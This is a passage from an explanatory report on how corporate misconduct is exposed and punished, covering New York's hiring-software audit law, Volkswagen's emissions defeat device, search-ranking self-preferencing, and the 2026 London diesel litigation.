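Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that employers published fell below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, possibly most, fail that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit can cost less than publishing it, because the maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case that costs the employer more.

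*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer search that found more audits. After hundreds of hours of work, the researchers had located 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024, but the reports covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city keeps no central register, and some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the same web address, erasing the earlier result.

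Official enforcement did little to fill the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review calling the responsible city agency's enforcement of the law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency waited for complaints, but the city's hotline misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. The agency had found one problem when it checked 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

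### Why the law produced so little pressure

Four features might explain why publicity worked in the other cases: a simple measurement that someone repeats, named competitors, a cheap fix and an audience able to act.

| Case | Repeated measure | Named competitors | Cost of the fix | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis | Error rate, tested twice | Three rivals in one study | Better training data and testing | Software buyers, press and campaigners |
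| Workplaces | Violations at each inspection | One employer per press release | Not measured | Workers, where unions are strong |
| Mines | Citations and injuries | Each owner in its own reports | 0.9% of productivity | Investors |
| Restaurants | Score and letter grade | Every inspected restaurant | Not measured | Diners |
| Hiring software | Impact ratio, often unpublished or overwritten | Few employers | Varies; some can stop using the tool | Job seekers, who rarely find the audits |

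The evidence is strongest that the audience matters. OSHA applied much the same policy in areas with strong and weak unions, and only employers in the strong-union areas responded. The mine safety records were already public, but safety improved once they also appeared in documents that investors read. Side-by-side comparison seems helpful but not essential, since OSHA's press releases had an effect even though each named only one employer. None of these studies compares cheap fixes with expensive ones, so the claim that cost matters is mostly a guess.

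The reports in New York clearly lacked an effective audience. Even trained students struggled to find them, and they contained too little explanation to help anyone decide where to apply. The cost of fixing a tool is a less convincing explanation, because an employer could avoid it by dropping the tool. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using its automated tools for jobs in the city.

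Who controlled publication probably mattered more than any of the four. Researchers tested the face-analysis programs without needing the companies' consent, and government inspectors examined the workplaces, mines and restaurants. In New York, by contrast, the employer decides whether the law applies, hires the auditor and posts the result.

Los Angeles County offers a partial test of this explanation, because some of its cities let restaurants choose whether to display their grades. Scores rose almost as much in those cities as where display was mandatory, although Jin and Leslie caution that owners may have expected it to become mandatory there too. Every inspected restaurant had received a grade, so diners could suspect that a restaurant not displaying one had done badly. A job seeker who finds no audit can't draw the same conclusion about an employer, because the employer may not use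 a hiring tool at all.

New York's experience is therefore weak evidence that publicity fails, because there was so little publicity. The city agency has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly and, where appropriate, to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. Those interviews and demonstrations could let it check an employer's claim that the law does not apply.

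## Whether outsiders can prove the misconduct

Job seekers in New York cannot test an employer's hiring software themselves, but anyone who doubts a car's emissions can borrow the car, fit it with instruments and drive it. Engineers at West Virginia University did this with two Volkswagens and published the results in May 2014. Their measurements fell well short of proving misconduct, and getting that proof took most of the 16 months before Volkswagen admitted to regulators, in September 2015, that it had used a defeat device.

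To prove misconduct, outsiders need reproducible evidence, meaning that other people can repeat the test and get the same result. The evidence must also rule out innocent explanations, such as a broken sensor, and tie the behaviour to a decision by the company (attribution).

Suppose a grocer's scale adds 50 grams to every bag. If several customers bring their own one-kilogram weights and the scale shows 1,050 grams each time, they have reproduced the fault. If the scale reads correctly whenever an inspector is in the shop, a worn spring doesn't explain the error. But showing who wanted the scale to behave this way takes something like a message from the grocer to the repairman.

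### How the software recognised the official test

US regulators test a car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The car follows a published speed profile. The certification profile, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. Because the profile is public, anyone can repeat the test fairly, but carmakers also know exactly what a test looks like.

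Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, reconstructed Volkswagen's defeat device from the engine-control software and its technical documentation. In the version they describe most fully, it worked like this:

1. When the engine started, the software assumed that a test was under way, provided that the air pressure and the coolant, fuel and oil temperatures fell within wide limits. Almost any ordinary start met these conditions.
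2. It tracked how far the car had travelled and how long ago it had first exceeded a set speed.
3. It compared time and distance with stored curves that followed known official tests. A car that had covered 30 kilometres after 1,877 seconds, for example, could not be on FTP-75.
4. Once the car had strayed from every stored curve, the software switched to its road settings.

Later software stored ten sets of curves instead of seven. Three of the ten also required the steering wheel to stay within 20 degrees of straight ahead, because drivers don't steer a car on rollers. Turning the wheel further than that for a full second ruled out those three.

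The engineers could set the software to treat doubtful cases as tests. If it misclassified an ordinary trip as a test, the emission controls merely stayed on for longer, whereas the opposite mistake could have made the car fail the test. But in its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that hardware began to fail in customers' cars around 2012, and that its engineers suspected the cars were spending too long in test mode. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when the software recognised a test. They also activated the steering check to make recognition more reliable.

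Test mode wore out parts because reducing nitrogen oxides causes problems elsewhere in the engine. Feeding exhaust back into the engine lowers nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which clogs the particulate filter. Contag and colleagues cite a New York State complaint alleging that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles at normal load, instead of the required 120,000. Some cars instead trap nitrogen oxides and have to burn extra fuel at least every few minutes to clear the trap. Others inject urea from a tank that needs refilling. In Volkswagen's larger 3.0-litre diesels, engineers at its subsidiary Audi reduced the urea dose on the road, which let them fit a smaller tank and keep the boot space.

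This code is unusually strong evidence of intent, because an engine has no mechanical need to store the time and distance of a government test. Documentation from Bosch, which supplied the engine computer, called the function an "acoustic condition". Contag and colleagues conclude that Bosch probably created the device and Volkswagen enabled it. They examined 926 software images, many of them from Volkswagen's own website for repair shops, and found potential defeat devices in 406.

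This analysis appeared in 2017, however, after Volkswagen had confessed. It shows that outsiders could have found strong evidence in the code, but those who exposed the company did so by measuring exhaust emissions.

### What the road tests measured

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned the West Virginia tests. The university proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The money paid for tests of three diesel cars. Two were Volkswagens with the same engine, but one controlled nitrogen oxides with a trap and the other with urea injection. The third, from another manufacturer, also used urea.

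*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) gives the averages below in grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, with multiples of the US limit of 0.043 in brackets.

| Test | Volkswagen with trap | Volkswagen with urea | Other make with urea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official test in the laboratory | 0.022 (0.5) | 0.016 (0.4) | Not reported |
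| Highway | 0.614 (14) | 0.344 (8) | 0.048 (1.1) |
| Los Angeles streets | 0.989 (23) | 0.809 (19) | 0.070 (1.6) |
| Hill road near Los Angeles | 1.505 (35) | 0.671 (16) | 0.409 (10) |
| San Diego streets | 1.480 (34) | 0.675 (16) | Not tested |
| San Francisco streets | Not tested | 0.815 (19) | 0.053 (1.2) |

Both Volkswagens passed the official test comfortably. On the hill road, the car with the nitrogen oxide (NOx) trap emitted 68 times as much NOx per kilometre as it had in the laboratory.

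The engineers also drove the urea-equipped Volkswagen nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, though they met the limit on flat stretches with the cruise control on. A single short trip on such a stretch could therefore have missed the problem.

Several innocent explanations fail on these results:

- **A faulty car.** The engineers scanned all three cars for fault codes and found none. Both Volkswagens had also just passed in the laboratory.
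- **A faulty instrument.** The engineers ran the portable equipment alongside laboratory instruments on one of the Volkswagens. The portable equipment read 0.015 grams per kilometre and the laboratory 0.018, a difference far too small to explain a nineteenfold excess.
- **An unusual driver.** Two drivers took turns on the repeated routes.
- **A cold engine.** The road tests began with warm engines, while the official test includes a cold start, when emission controls do little. This should have made the cars look cleaner on the road.
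- **Filter cleaning.** Diesel cars periodically burn the soot off their filters, and this raised emissions from the car with the trap. But on the highway it emitted about ten times the limit even in the run without cleaning.

The Los Angeles city routes are stronger evidence than the hill road, where the other manufacturer's car also emitted ten times the limit. On the same city streets, that car came fairly close to the limit, while the Volkswagens emitted about twenty times the limit.

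Even so, the study did not establish cheating. Thompson and colleagues offered four possible reasons why the two urea-equipped cars differed so much: the control software, the type of catalyst, a catalyst too small for the engine, or a decision to inject less urea so that owners could refill less often. Some of these would mean poor design rather than a defeat device. US law also let carmakers reduce emission controls on the road in some circumstances, for example to protect the engine from damage. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars and took the clean laboratory results as further confirmation that the Volkswagens were "operating as intended".

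### From the first results to the admission

Some Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, two months before publication. In April an internal task force briefed a senior quality manager on the findings and on the fines per car the company could face if regulators discovered the software. Volkswagen later admitted that senior employees then chose to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate.

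They had to convince the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which works alongside the federal EPA and issues its own approvals for cars sold in the state. In October 2014 Volkswagen employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical issues explained the road results. *How Volkswagen Fooled Regulators Around the World* (Kim and Kerley, 2015) quotes a CARB spokesman who recalled that the company blamed one thing or another "in meeting after meeting". Each time, CARB staff went back to their laboratory, tried to fix the problem themselves, and got the same result.

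In December 2014 Volkswagen recalled cars to install new software and assured regulators that this would solve the problem. CARB tested some of the recalled cars in May 2015 and, according to a first-hand account in the University of Michigan's *The LSA Alum Who Exposed Volkswagen*, found that emissions had fallen but still exceeded the standard. Volkswagen also admitted that a software update from around 2014, which its employees had described as an improvement, used the steering wheel to detect tests more accurately.

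Before the recall, Volkswagen could respond to each bad emissions reading by suggesting another possible cause. In the recall, it named a specific cause and supplied a remedy, which CARB could test. The remedy failed, so any new excuse would also require Volkswagen to explain why it had misdiagnosed its own engine.

Regulators then threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models, which would have prevented the company from selling them in the United States. Managers asked for a briefing and received it on 27 July. On 5 August two employees met a CARB official and again said nothing about the software. On 18 August managers approved a script for continuing to conceal it at a meeting with CARB the next day. An employee at that meeting ignored the script and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer and on the road.

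A senior Volkswagen manager formally admitted to the defeat device on 3 September. The company disclosed that all three generations of its 2.0-litre engine had a second set of settings for certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The EPA published its notice of violation on 18 September, and CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* announced that both agencies had opened investigations.

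Nearly all the evidence about who decided what came from inside Volkswagen. The facts the company admitted in its agreement with the US Department of Justice include a May 2006 email in which an engineer warned that a function borrowed from Audi was "pure" cycle-beating, meaning it was meant to defeat the test. That November, employees explained the device to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand, who approved it and told them, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012 two senior managers told engineers to destroy a document illustrating how the software worked.

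Some of this evidence nearly disappeared because, as Volkswagen prepared its admission, employees deleted files that they expected lawyers to order them to keep. The company's general counsel acknowledged the deletions in court in March 2017, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported, and a prosecutor called the scheme a "calculated offense". The agreement describes managers below the company's top management board, so it attributes the scheme to Volkswagen without establishing that the board approved it.

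### Which step was decisive

The road tests started the investigation, but publishing them did little by itself. The report called the cars Vehicles A, B and C, so unlike Gender Shades, it did not publicly name a company. The researchers also had no power to demand an explanation.

Volkswagen kept up its concealment for more than a year, then abandoned it within weeks of the July briefing. The most obvious possible reason is the threat to withhold certification, but CARB had already made a similar threat over the 3.0-litre diesels, and it had failed.

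In January 2015 CARB told Volkswagen it would not approve the 2016 models with that engine until Audi confirmed they did not share the smaller engine's problem. On 24 March Audi employees falsely assured CARB that the models did not, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

| | 2.0-litre cars | 3.0-litre cars |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence CARB had when it made the threat | Road tests and its own repeated retests | Suspicion based on the smaller engine |
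| Company's answer | Excuses, then a recall that failed | A denial |
| Result | Admission in September 2015 | Approval in March 2015 |

The comparison suggests that the retests were decisive. The threat gave Volkswagen a reason to answer, and the retests let CARB recognise a false answer. For the larger engine, CARB had only the company's statements to rely on. That November the EPA alleged that the 3.0-litre cars also had a defeat device. Volkswagen denied it the same day, and Audi admitted it 17 days later.

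Two engines from one corporate group are weak evidence for a general rule, and chance played a part. If the employee had followed the script on 19 August, Volkswagen might have held out longer, though CARB could still have refused the certificate.

CARB was also unusually well prepared. The West Virginia team had tested both Volkswagens in CARB's own laboratory, where the cars passed, so CARB could repeat the work there. CAFEE (2019), the university centre that ran the study, says in a slide that the ICCT initiated the work, the university investigated, CARB "carried the torch" and "serendipity played a major role".

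With only $69,000 and no legal powers, outsiders produced a result that others could repeat and ruled out the simplest excuses. Ruling out the rest took a regulator with a laboratory and the power to block sales, and establishing who was responsible took a confession followed by a criminal investigation.

### What happened to the cars

In January 2016, CARB rejected Volkswagen's first repair plan after the admission, as it announced in *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*. In June, Volkswagen agreed to a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion for the 2.0-litre cars, according to EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*. Owners could sell their cars back to the company or keep them and have them modified if regulators approved a repair.

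The agencies approved the first modification in January 2017, and only for cars from the 2015 model year. Environmental Protection's *CARB and EPA Approve Fix for Some VW 2.0 Liter Diesel Vehicles* (2017) reports that the modification added a second nitrogen oxide sensor and a new catalyst, and that the agencies expected it to cut excess emissions by 80 to 90%. The EPA approved further modifications that year but refused one for Passats with manual gearboxes.

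A car still exceeds the limit after a repair that cuts its excess emissions by 80 to 90%. If it emitted 20 times the limit before the repair, its excess was 19 times the limit, and the repair would leave it at roughly three to five times the limit. The newest cars may have emitted less than that before the repair, so this calculation is only an illustration.

The modified cars should pollute far less than before but may never be as clean as buyers were told. A bought-back car stops polluting unless someone puts it back on the road unrepaired. On the 0–2 scale, Volkswagen scores a 2 for correction on the cars it took off the road and between 1 and 2 on those it modified. The 80 to 90% figure was a forecast, and only tests of repaired cars in everyday use could confirm it.

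### Why rankings and moderation are harder to prove

A car is unusually good evidence, partly because its exhaust has a legal limit. Anyone can also buy one, and its software stays in the car after the sale, so the company has to recall the car to change it. A search engine or social network runs on the company's own computers, so the company can change it between an accusation and the next test without telling anyone.

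| Part of the proof | Diesel emissions | Search rankings | Moderation decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the result | Drive the same model again | Repeat the search, though results vary by user, place and date | Often impossible, since a decision may concern a single post |
| Ruling out innocent explanations | Compare the road with the laboratory and the legal limit | Agree first on what deserved to rank higher | Separate hidden posts from unpopular ones |
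| Attribution | Internal documents or a confession | Internal documents, including records of ranking changes | Internal documents and the log of each decision |

Suppose a social network hides posts that criticise it and denies doing so. A user whose posts fall from 1,000 views to 200 cannot tell whether the network is hiding them or readers have lost interest. A researcher could open 200 pairs of matching accounts. In each pair, one account would post a complaint about the network and the other would post the same complaint about a rival. If the complaints about the network got half as many views on average, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and another team could repeat the experiment.

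The network could still say that its users find complaints about the network dull or report them more often, and that its software merely responds to users. Volkswagen similarly claimed that driving patterns explained the road results. CARB could test that claim by driving the cars itself, but a researcher cannot swap one network's users for another's. The network's log might record why the software demoted each post, but the network controls who can see it.

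Logs do not always settle the question either. Even Twitter's researchers could not explain why its timeline favoured right-wing posts. A ranking sometimes favours one side without anyone having decided that it should. It is much harder to imagine engine software containing the time and distance of a government test by accident.

Search rankings also have no numerical standard comparable to the emissions limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre. If a rival argues that it deserved the top place, the search company can reply that users prefer the company's own service, and the company holds most of the click data that could help test that claim.

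Outsiders can avoid that argument when a company makes a flat factual claim, as Google did about hard-coded placements. A promise to show "the most relevant results" is much harder to disprove, so companies that expect audits have good reason to prefer such wording.

Volkswagen's critics had precise measurements but lacked the emails. With moderation, evidence often arrives in the opposite order. A leak may show that staff discussed hiding certain posts, which helps with attribution, while outsiders still cannot tell how many posts they hid or whether the practice continues.

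## Whether the exposed conduct broke a rule

Proof of what software does leads to a legal penalty only if a rule forbids what the software does. American Airlines admitted that its reservation screens favoured its own flights. Anyone could see that Google put its own shopping results at the top of the page, and several governments found diesel cars exceeding the emission limits outside the official test. In all three cases, the harder question was what the law required of the company.

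### Airline reservation screens

When American Airlines' president defended SABRE's bias before Congress, no regulation governed how reservation systems ordered flights. Rivals could sue under antitrust law, but they would have had to prove that the bias harmed competition, which is much harder than proving that it existed.

The Civil Aeronautics Board, then the federal airline regulator, closed the gap in 1984 with regulations that barred airline-owned systems from using an airline's identity to order flights and required them to disclose their sorting criteria. A system could still rank flights by price or journey time if it treated every airline alike. United Airlines, which owned a competing system, challenged the regulations, and a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld them in 1985. The judges reasoned that the Board could ban an unfair practice before it became serious enough to violate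 antitrust law.

By 2004, US airlines had sold their stakes in the reservation systems and travellers could compare flights online. The Department of Transportation, which had inherited the regulations, decided they were no longer needed and let the ban on display bias expire on 31 July. After that, biased displays no longer broke a specific rule, though the department kept its general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices.

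### Google's shopping results

When someone searched for a product, Google often showed a box of its own shopping results, with pictures and prices, at or near the top of the page. Rival price-comparison sites appeared only among the ordinary links. Announcing its decision in 2017, the European Commission said Google's algorithms demoted these sites but exempted its own service. The best-placed rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results, while the first page received about 95% of clicks on ordinary links.

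The US Federal Trade Commission had looked at much the same practice and closed its case in January 2013. The commissioners concluded that Google had changed its results page mainly to improve it for users, and that any harm to rivals was incidental. Their staff had found the question close but, in a 2012 memo that later became public, advised against suing over the ranking. The staff did recommend suing over some of Google's other conduct.

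The two authorities applied different rules. US antitrust law generally lets even a dominant company favour its own product if doing so plausibly makes the product better. EU law gives a dominant company a "special responsibility" not to distort competition. Under that rule, the European Commission found that Google had used its strength in general search to promote a separate service that was not winning on merit, and fined it €2.42 billion.

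The evidence also differed, which complicates the comparison. The European investigation ran four years longer and drew on about 1.7 billion search queries. Still, nobody in the United States seriously disputed that Google gave its own results better positions. More data would have helped measure the harm to rivals, but it would not have settled whether giving users a better page excused that harm.

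Google appealed, and in 2021 the EU's General Court upheld the fine but rejected the Commission's finding that the conduct had also harmed competition in general search. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's second appeal in 2024. Since September 2017, rival comparison sites have been able to bid for places in the shopping box on Google's results page, and Google's own shopping unit has had to bid against them.

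The EU later wrote a rule similar to the one for airline screens. Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act has forbidden the largest platforms from ranking their own services above similar ones from other companies. Regulators no longer have to prove that the ranking harmed competition. In March 2025, the Commission took the preliminary view that Google Search was breaking this rule with its shopping, hotel, transport and other results. That view is an allegation rather than a finding, and Google disputed it.

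### Twenty cars in a London court

On 10 July 2026 the High Court in London decided the main legal questions in claims by about 1.6 million diesel car owners who alleged that their cars contained defeat devices. Cockerill (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, rejected most of the allegations.

The owners did not allege that any of these cars had the device that Volkswagen admitted using in the United States. English law on that device was already fairly clear. In 2020 a different judge had ruled in *Crossley & Ors v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft & Ors* that Volkswagen's switch between a test mode and a road mode was a defeat device, and Cockerill agreed.

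The claims covered 16 manufacturers. To avoid trying each case separately, the court chose 20 sample cars from five of them: Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën (now part of Stellantis). The companies built the cars between 2012 and 2017, according to the High Court's press summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026). Engineers examined the original and updated engine software, reinstalled old versions, and tested the cars in the laboratory and on the road. The experts' reports ran to more than 10,000 pages.

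The owners therefore had much better access to the software than most outsiders get. But both sides agreed that the regulation governing these cars applied its emission limits only in the official laboratory test, which weakened the road tests as evidence. A car that emitted ten times the limit on the road did not break the rule unless it contained a prohibited defeat device.

After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, German and French governments tested cars from many manufacturers. British officials found no other carmaker using software like Volkswagen's, but many cars far exceeded emissions limits on the road. In the German tests, every manufacturer had cars that exceeded the limits when testers varied the official procedure, for example by starting with a warm engine. When the governments asked why, most companies said they were protecting engine parts.

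### Emission controls that depend on temperature

The car fed some exhaust gas back into its engine to lower nitrogen oxides, and many of the roughly 40 alleged devices changed how much. This recirculation can leave soot and a sticky varnish in the valves and pipes, particularly in cold weather. A stuck valve can make the engine stall or lose power. Between 2003 and 2007, Renault recorded about 6,000 incidents a month involving its cars' recirculation systems, though not all were dangerous.

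Carmakers often programmed cars to recirculate exhaust gas fully only within a range of temperatures, known as a thermal window. This can protect the engine, but it can also save the company the cost of better parts. If the range includes the temperature of the test laboratory, regulators will test the car only when it runs cleanest.

The EU regulation defines a defeat device as a design element with three features:

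- It senses something, such as temperature or speed.
- It does so for the purpose of changing how the emission controls work.
- It makes those controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use.

The owners argued that this covered any setting that made the controls work less well on the road than in the test. Some carmakers argued that it covered only true cheating. Cockerill sided largely with the carmakers. She held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test, or the limits within which it takes place, and that its purpose must be to make the controls work better when it senses them. That purpose can be inferred from how the device operates.

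Two invented cars show the difference. The official test lasted just under 20 minutes, in a laboratory kept between 20 and 30°C.

- **Car A** recirculates less exhaust whenever the air is colder than 10°C.
- **Car B** recirculates fully for 20 minutes after any start between 20 and 30°C, then cuts back.

Under Cockerill's definition, Car B has a defeat device because its settings follow the test. Car A probably does not, because its software responds to cold weather wherever the car is. But Car A could emit more nitrogen oxides than Car B over a year in a country with long winters. Under the broader definition that the EU's Court of Justice has applied, both cars have a defeat device, and each manufacturer would need to show that an exception covers its device.

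### How the EU court reached a different answer

In December 2020 the Court of Justice held that software that detects the official test and improves emission controls during it is a defeat device, even if the controls sometimes work equally well on the road. English courts must still follow this ruling because it came before the Brexit transition ended.

The EU court went further in 2022, in GSMB Invest. A Volkswagen car met the limits only when the air was between 15 and 33°C and the car was below 1,000 metres. The judges held that this thermal window was a defeat device because Europeans often drive in colder weather. In a related case, the software that replaced Volkswagen's original cheating software cut recirculation to 85% in cool weather and to zero below −9°C. The court held that even the reduction to 85% made it a defeat device.

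Cockerill was free to depart from the EU court's post-Brexit rulings, and she declined to follow GSMB Invest. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) reports that she found a factual error by the referring national court and flaws in the EU court's legal reasoning. She noted that the EU judges had worked from limited and not entirely consistent facts. In one passage recirculation fell gradually to zero, while in another the car stopped cleaning its exhaust altogether below 15°C.

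The two courts also disagreed about when a manufacturer may use a defeat device to protect the car.

| Question | EU Court of Justice | High Court in London |
|---|---|---|
| Must the device respond to the test? | No | Yes |
| Which conditions count as normal? | Those usual across the EU | 3–30°C, up to 600 metres above sea level and up to 95% of the car's torque and engine speed |
| Which parts may the device protect? | The engine, not the recirculation valve, its cooler or the soot filter | The engine, including its emission controls |
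| Must it both protect the engine and keep the car safe? | Yes | No, either is enough |
| Can the exception cover a device that operates for most of the year? | No | Yes |

The London court's range for normal conditions would matter only if a higher court adopted a broader definition. Both courts agreed that gradual wear is no excuse. The risk has to be sudden or immediate, and serious enough to make driving dangerous.

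There is a good practical argument for Cockerill's definition. The owners wanted the controls to work almost as well at −15°C or 40°C as in the laboratory. By that standard, a device that briefly cut recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point at −10°C would have been illegal, and nearly every diesel car of the period would probably have been illegal too. Engineers would have had no clear standard to design to. Dan Carder, whose team at West Virginia University had tested the Volkswagens, said he did not envy the court having to draw a line for emissions outside the test.

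The broader definition fits the purpose of the law better. People breathe the exhaust that cars emit on the road, and a regulation that prohibits only test recognition lets a company pass the test and neglect emissions outside it. Cockerill's definition also gives the phrase about normal use little effect. She found it unnecessary to decide what normal conditions were except as a fallback, which gives the owners an obvious ground for appeal.

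### The two devices that broke the rule

Two devices met even the narrow definition. New Law Journal's *Mercedes 'Dieselgate' trial given green light* (2026) reported that they were in three of the 20 cars, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroëns.

Constable (2026), in a later judgment in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, describes how the Mercedes device worked. It kept the engine cooler than usual. The owners argued that this stopped other software from cutting recirculation, which it would otherwise have done once the engine warmed up. The device checked the air and oil temperatures and the atmospheric pressure, and it operated in the conditions of the official test. A timer let it run slightly longer than the test lasted.

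In the Mercedes case, unlike Volkswagen's, Cockerill had few documents and no confession. She inferred the device's purpose from how it worked, the lack of a credible explanation from the company's engineering expert, and the findings of the German vehicle regulator. This suggests that outsiders can sometimes establish intent from the design alone, if they can examine the software and question the people who defend it.

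The Peugeot-Citroën device split the main injection of fuel into two. It had a timer and came on only when seven measurements fell within set ranges, which matched conditions in the most demanding part of the test, a simulated motorway drive. In road tests of all the cars that had it, the device ran for a single second. Cockerill accepted that its main purpose was to reduce noise and soot, but she found that it was a defeat device because it was set up to deliver its greatest benefit in the test.

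In the Mercedes case, Cockerill was not satisfied that the device made the emission controls less effective on the road, but her definition did not require the owners to prove that. A car can therefore contain an illegal device with no proven effect on air quality, while another complies with the law despite polluting heavily on cold days.

### How much the definition mattered

Cockerill also set out what she would have decided under a broader definition. The table combines her findings with Constable's count and groups the allegations by type, so one entry may concern several cars.

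| Carmaker | Sample cars | Alleged devices | Prohibited | Prohibited under the broader definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Peugeot-Citroën | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Renault | 3 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Nissan | 3 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Ford | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 38 | 2 | 12 |

On these figures, the broader definition would have raised the number of prohibited devices from two to twelve. The owners' lawyers calculated that twelve of the 20 cars would have had at least one prohibited device. Renault and Nissan, which won outright, would each have lost on half the allegations against them. Cockerill added that the carmakers' safety arguments would mostly have failed on the evidence before her.

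But 26 of the 38 allegations would have failed anyway. Some devices operated only outside normal conditions. For others, the owners had not shown that the emission controls became less effective, and Cockerill thought that studying the software without test data would rarely be enough to show this. The carmakers therefore succeeded partly because of the definition, but more because of other weaknesses in the case.

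The broader definition would have added devices to the list, but it would probably also have removed the Mercedes cooling device, because that device had no proven effect on the emission controls. Brick Court Chambers' *Judgment handed down in Diesel Emissions litigation* (2026), written by barristers who represented Mercedes, says the one device that would have counted in its place was present in two sample cars.

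The figures for Ford are uncertain. The court's press summary, using a broader definition, refers to devices in every lead manufacturer's cars, while Constable's later list has none for Ford. Cockerill found that some Ford settings might have qualified, but that the owners had not proved most of them reduced the effectiveness of the controls. The discrepancy may come from how these unproven settings were counted.

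### The appeal and the damages trial

On 8 October 2026 Cockerill refused the owners permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). The owners can still ask the Court of Appeal directly, and their lawyers said they intended to in Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026). The victories of Ford, Renault and Nissan are not yet final. If the Court of Appeal adopts a broader definition, it can use Cockerill's alternative findings to see which devices to look at first.

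The owners won one important point when Cockerill held that someone who buys a car with a prohibited defeat device can sue the manufacturer for damages, even though the regulation does not expressly say so. But she rejected the argument that every such device automatically breaches the contract of sale, because a court has to consider all the circumstances of the purchase.

A trial on how to calculate damages was due in the autumn. The owners asked Constable to postpone it until after the appeal. He agreed for the other carmakers but let the trial against Mercedes go ahead, because it could settle questions that affect the remaining claims. In November, Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reported the company's argument that motorists had suffered no loss. Starting in December 2015, Mercedes had offered free software updates that removed the device.

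Martyn Day, one of the owners' lawyers, argued in Legal Futures' *Appeal in offing after Dieselgate ruling goes largely for car makers* that if other British courts follow the ruling, Great Britain will be the only significant place in Europe where manufacturers can freely sell cars with these devices. He probably overstated the effect on new cars, because regulators tightened the rules after the Volkswagen scandal. From 2016 manufacturers had to tell regulators about every strategy that changed the normal emission controls and the conditions that triggered it, and by July 2017 they also had to declare that their cars had no prohibited defeat devices.

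### Escaping a penalty and breaking no rule

In the London case, a court examined the allegations against Ford, Renault and Nissan at length and found no breach, and the companies have paid no damages. The cars that governments tested often polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. But unless an appeal changes the court's finding, the three companies do not belong on the 0–2 scale, because there was no misconduct to penalize or correct.

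Mercedes does belong on it. A court found that one of its devices was illegal, and both sides accept that the software updates removed it, so the company scores 2 for correction on the cars that received an update. Its penalty can't be scored until the damages trial ends. If the court decides that owners lost nothing, Mercedes will be a real example of misconduct without a penalty, because it will have broken the rule and, at least in this litigation, paid owners nothing for it.

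In other cases, it is less clear whether the conduct was illegal. The Federal Trade Commission's decision to close its Google investigation did not establish that the ranking was lawful, since an agency can drop a case it doubts it would win. RealPage's settlement likewise left its liability undecided. American Airlines' screens, by contrast, broke no display rule before 1984.

Conduct found to be lawful can still be harmful. The nitrogen oxides from a car with a legal thermal window damage people's lungs as much as those from a car with a cheating device. Heavier fines would not deter the legal design, because no court could impose them. The rule itself has to change. Since September 2017, new car models in the EU and Britain have had to pass an emissions test on the road as well as in the laboratory.

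## Whether being caught costs more than the conduct earned

When a rule does forbid the conduct, breaking it can still be profitable. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that people commit crimes when they expect to gain more than they lose. For a company, misconduct pays when

G > p × L

G is what the conduct earns, p is the chance of being caught, and L is the company's total loss if it is caught, including fines, damages, repairs and customers who leave.

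French prosecutors suspect that Volkswagen made a calculation of this kind. They cited a 2021 experts' report that concluded the company had used its test-cheating software under a "cost-benefit" strategy "approved by management" (Daudin, 2025, *France demands Volkswagen faces new trial over Dieselgate emissions*). Volkswagen contests the fraud accusations.

### Deciding to start and deciding to stop

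The hypothetical delivery app that keeps $10 million a year of its drivers' tips might instead risk a much bigger loss than the $2 million fine in the earlier example.

Before starting, the company expects to keep the tips for five years, so G is $50 million. It puts the chance of being caught at 20% and the total loss if caught, L, at $100 million. The expected loss is 0.2 × $100 million, or $20 million, so keeping the tips looks profitable. To deter the company, L would have to exceed $50 million / 0.2, or $250 million.

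Now suppose that a regulator catches the company after five years and it loses the full $100 million. It has lost twice what it earned. But it can't get that money back by changing its behaviour, so the decision about what to do next depends only on future amounts. Continuing pays when

B + C > q × S

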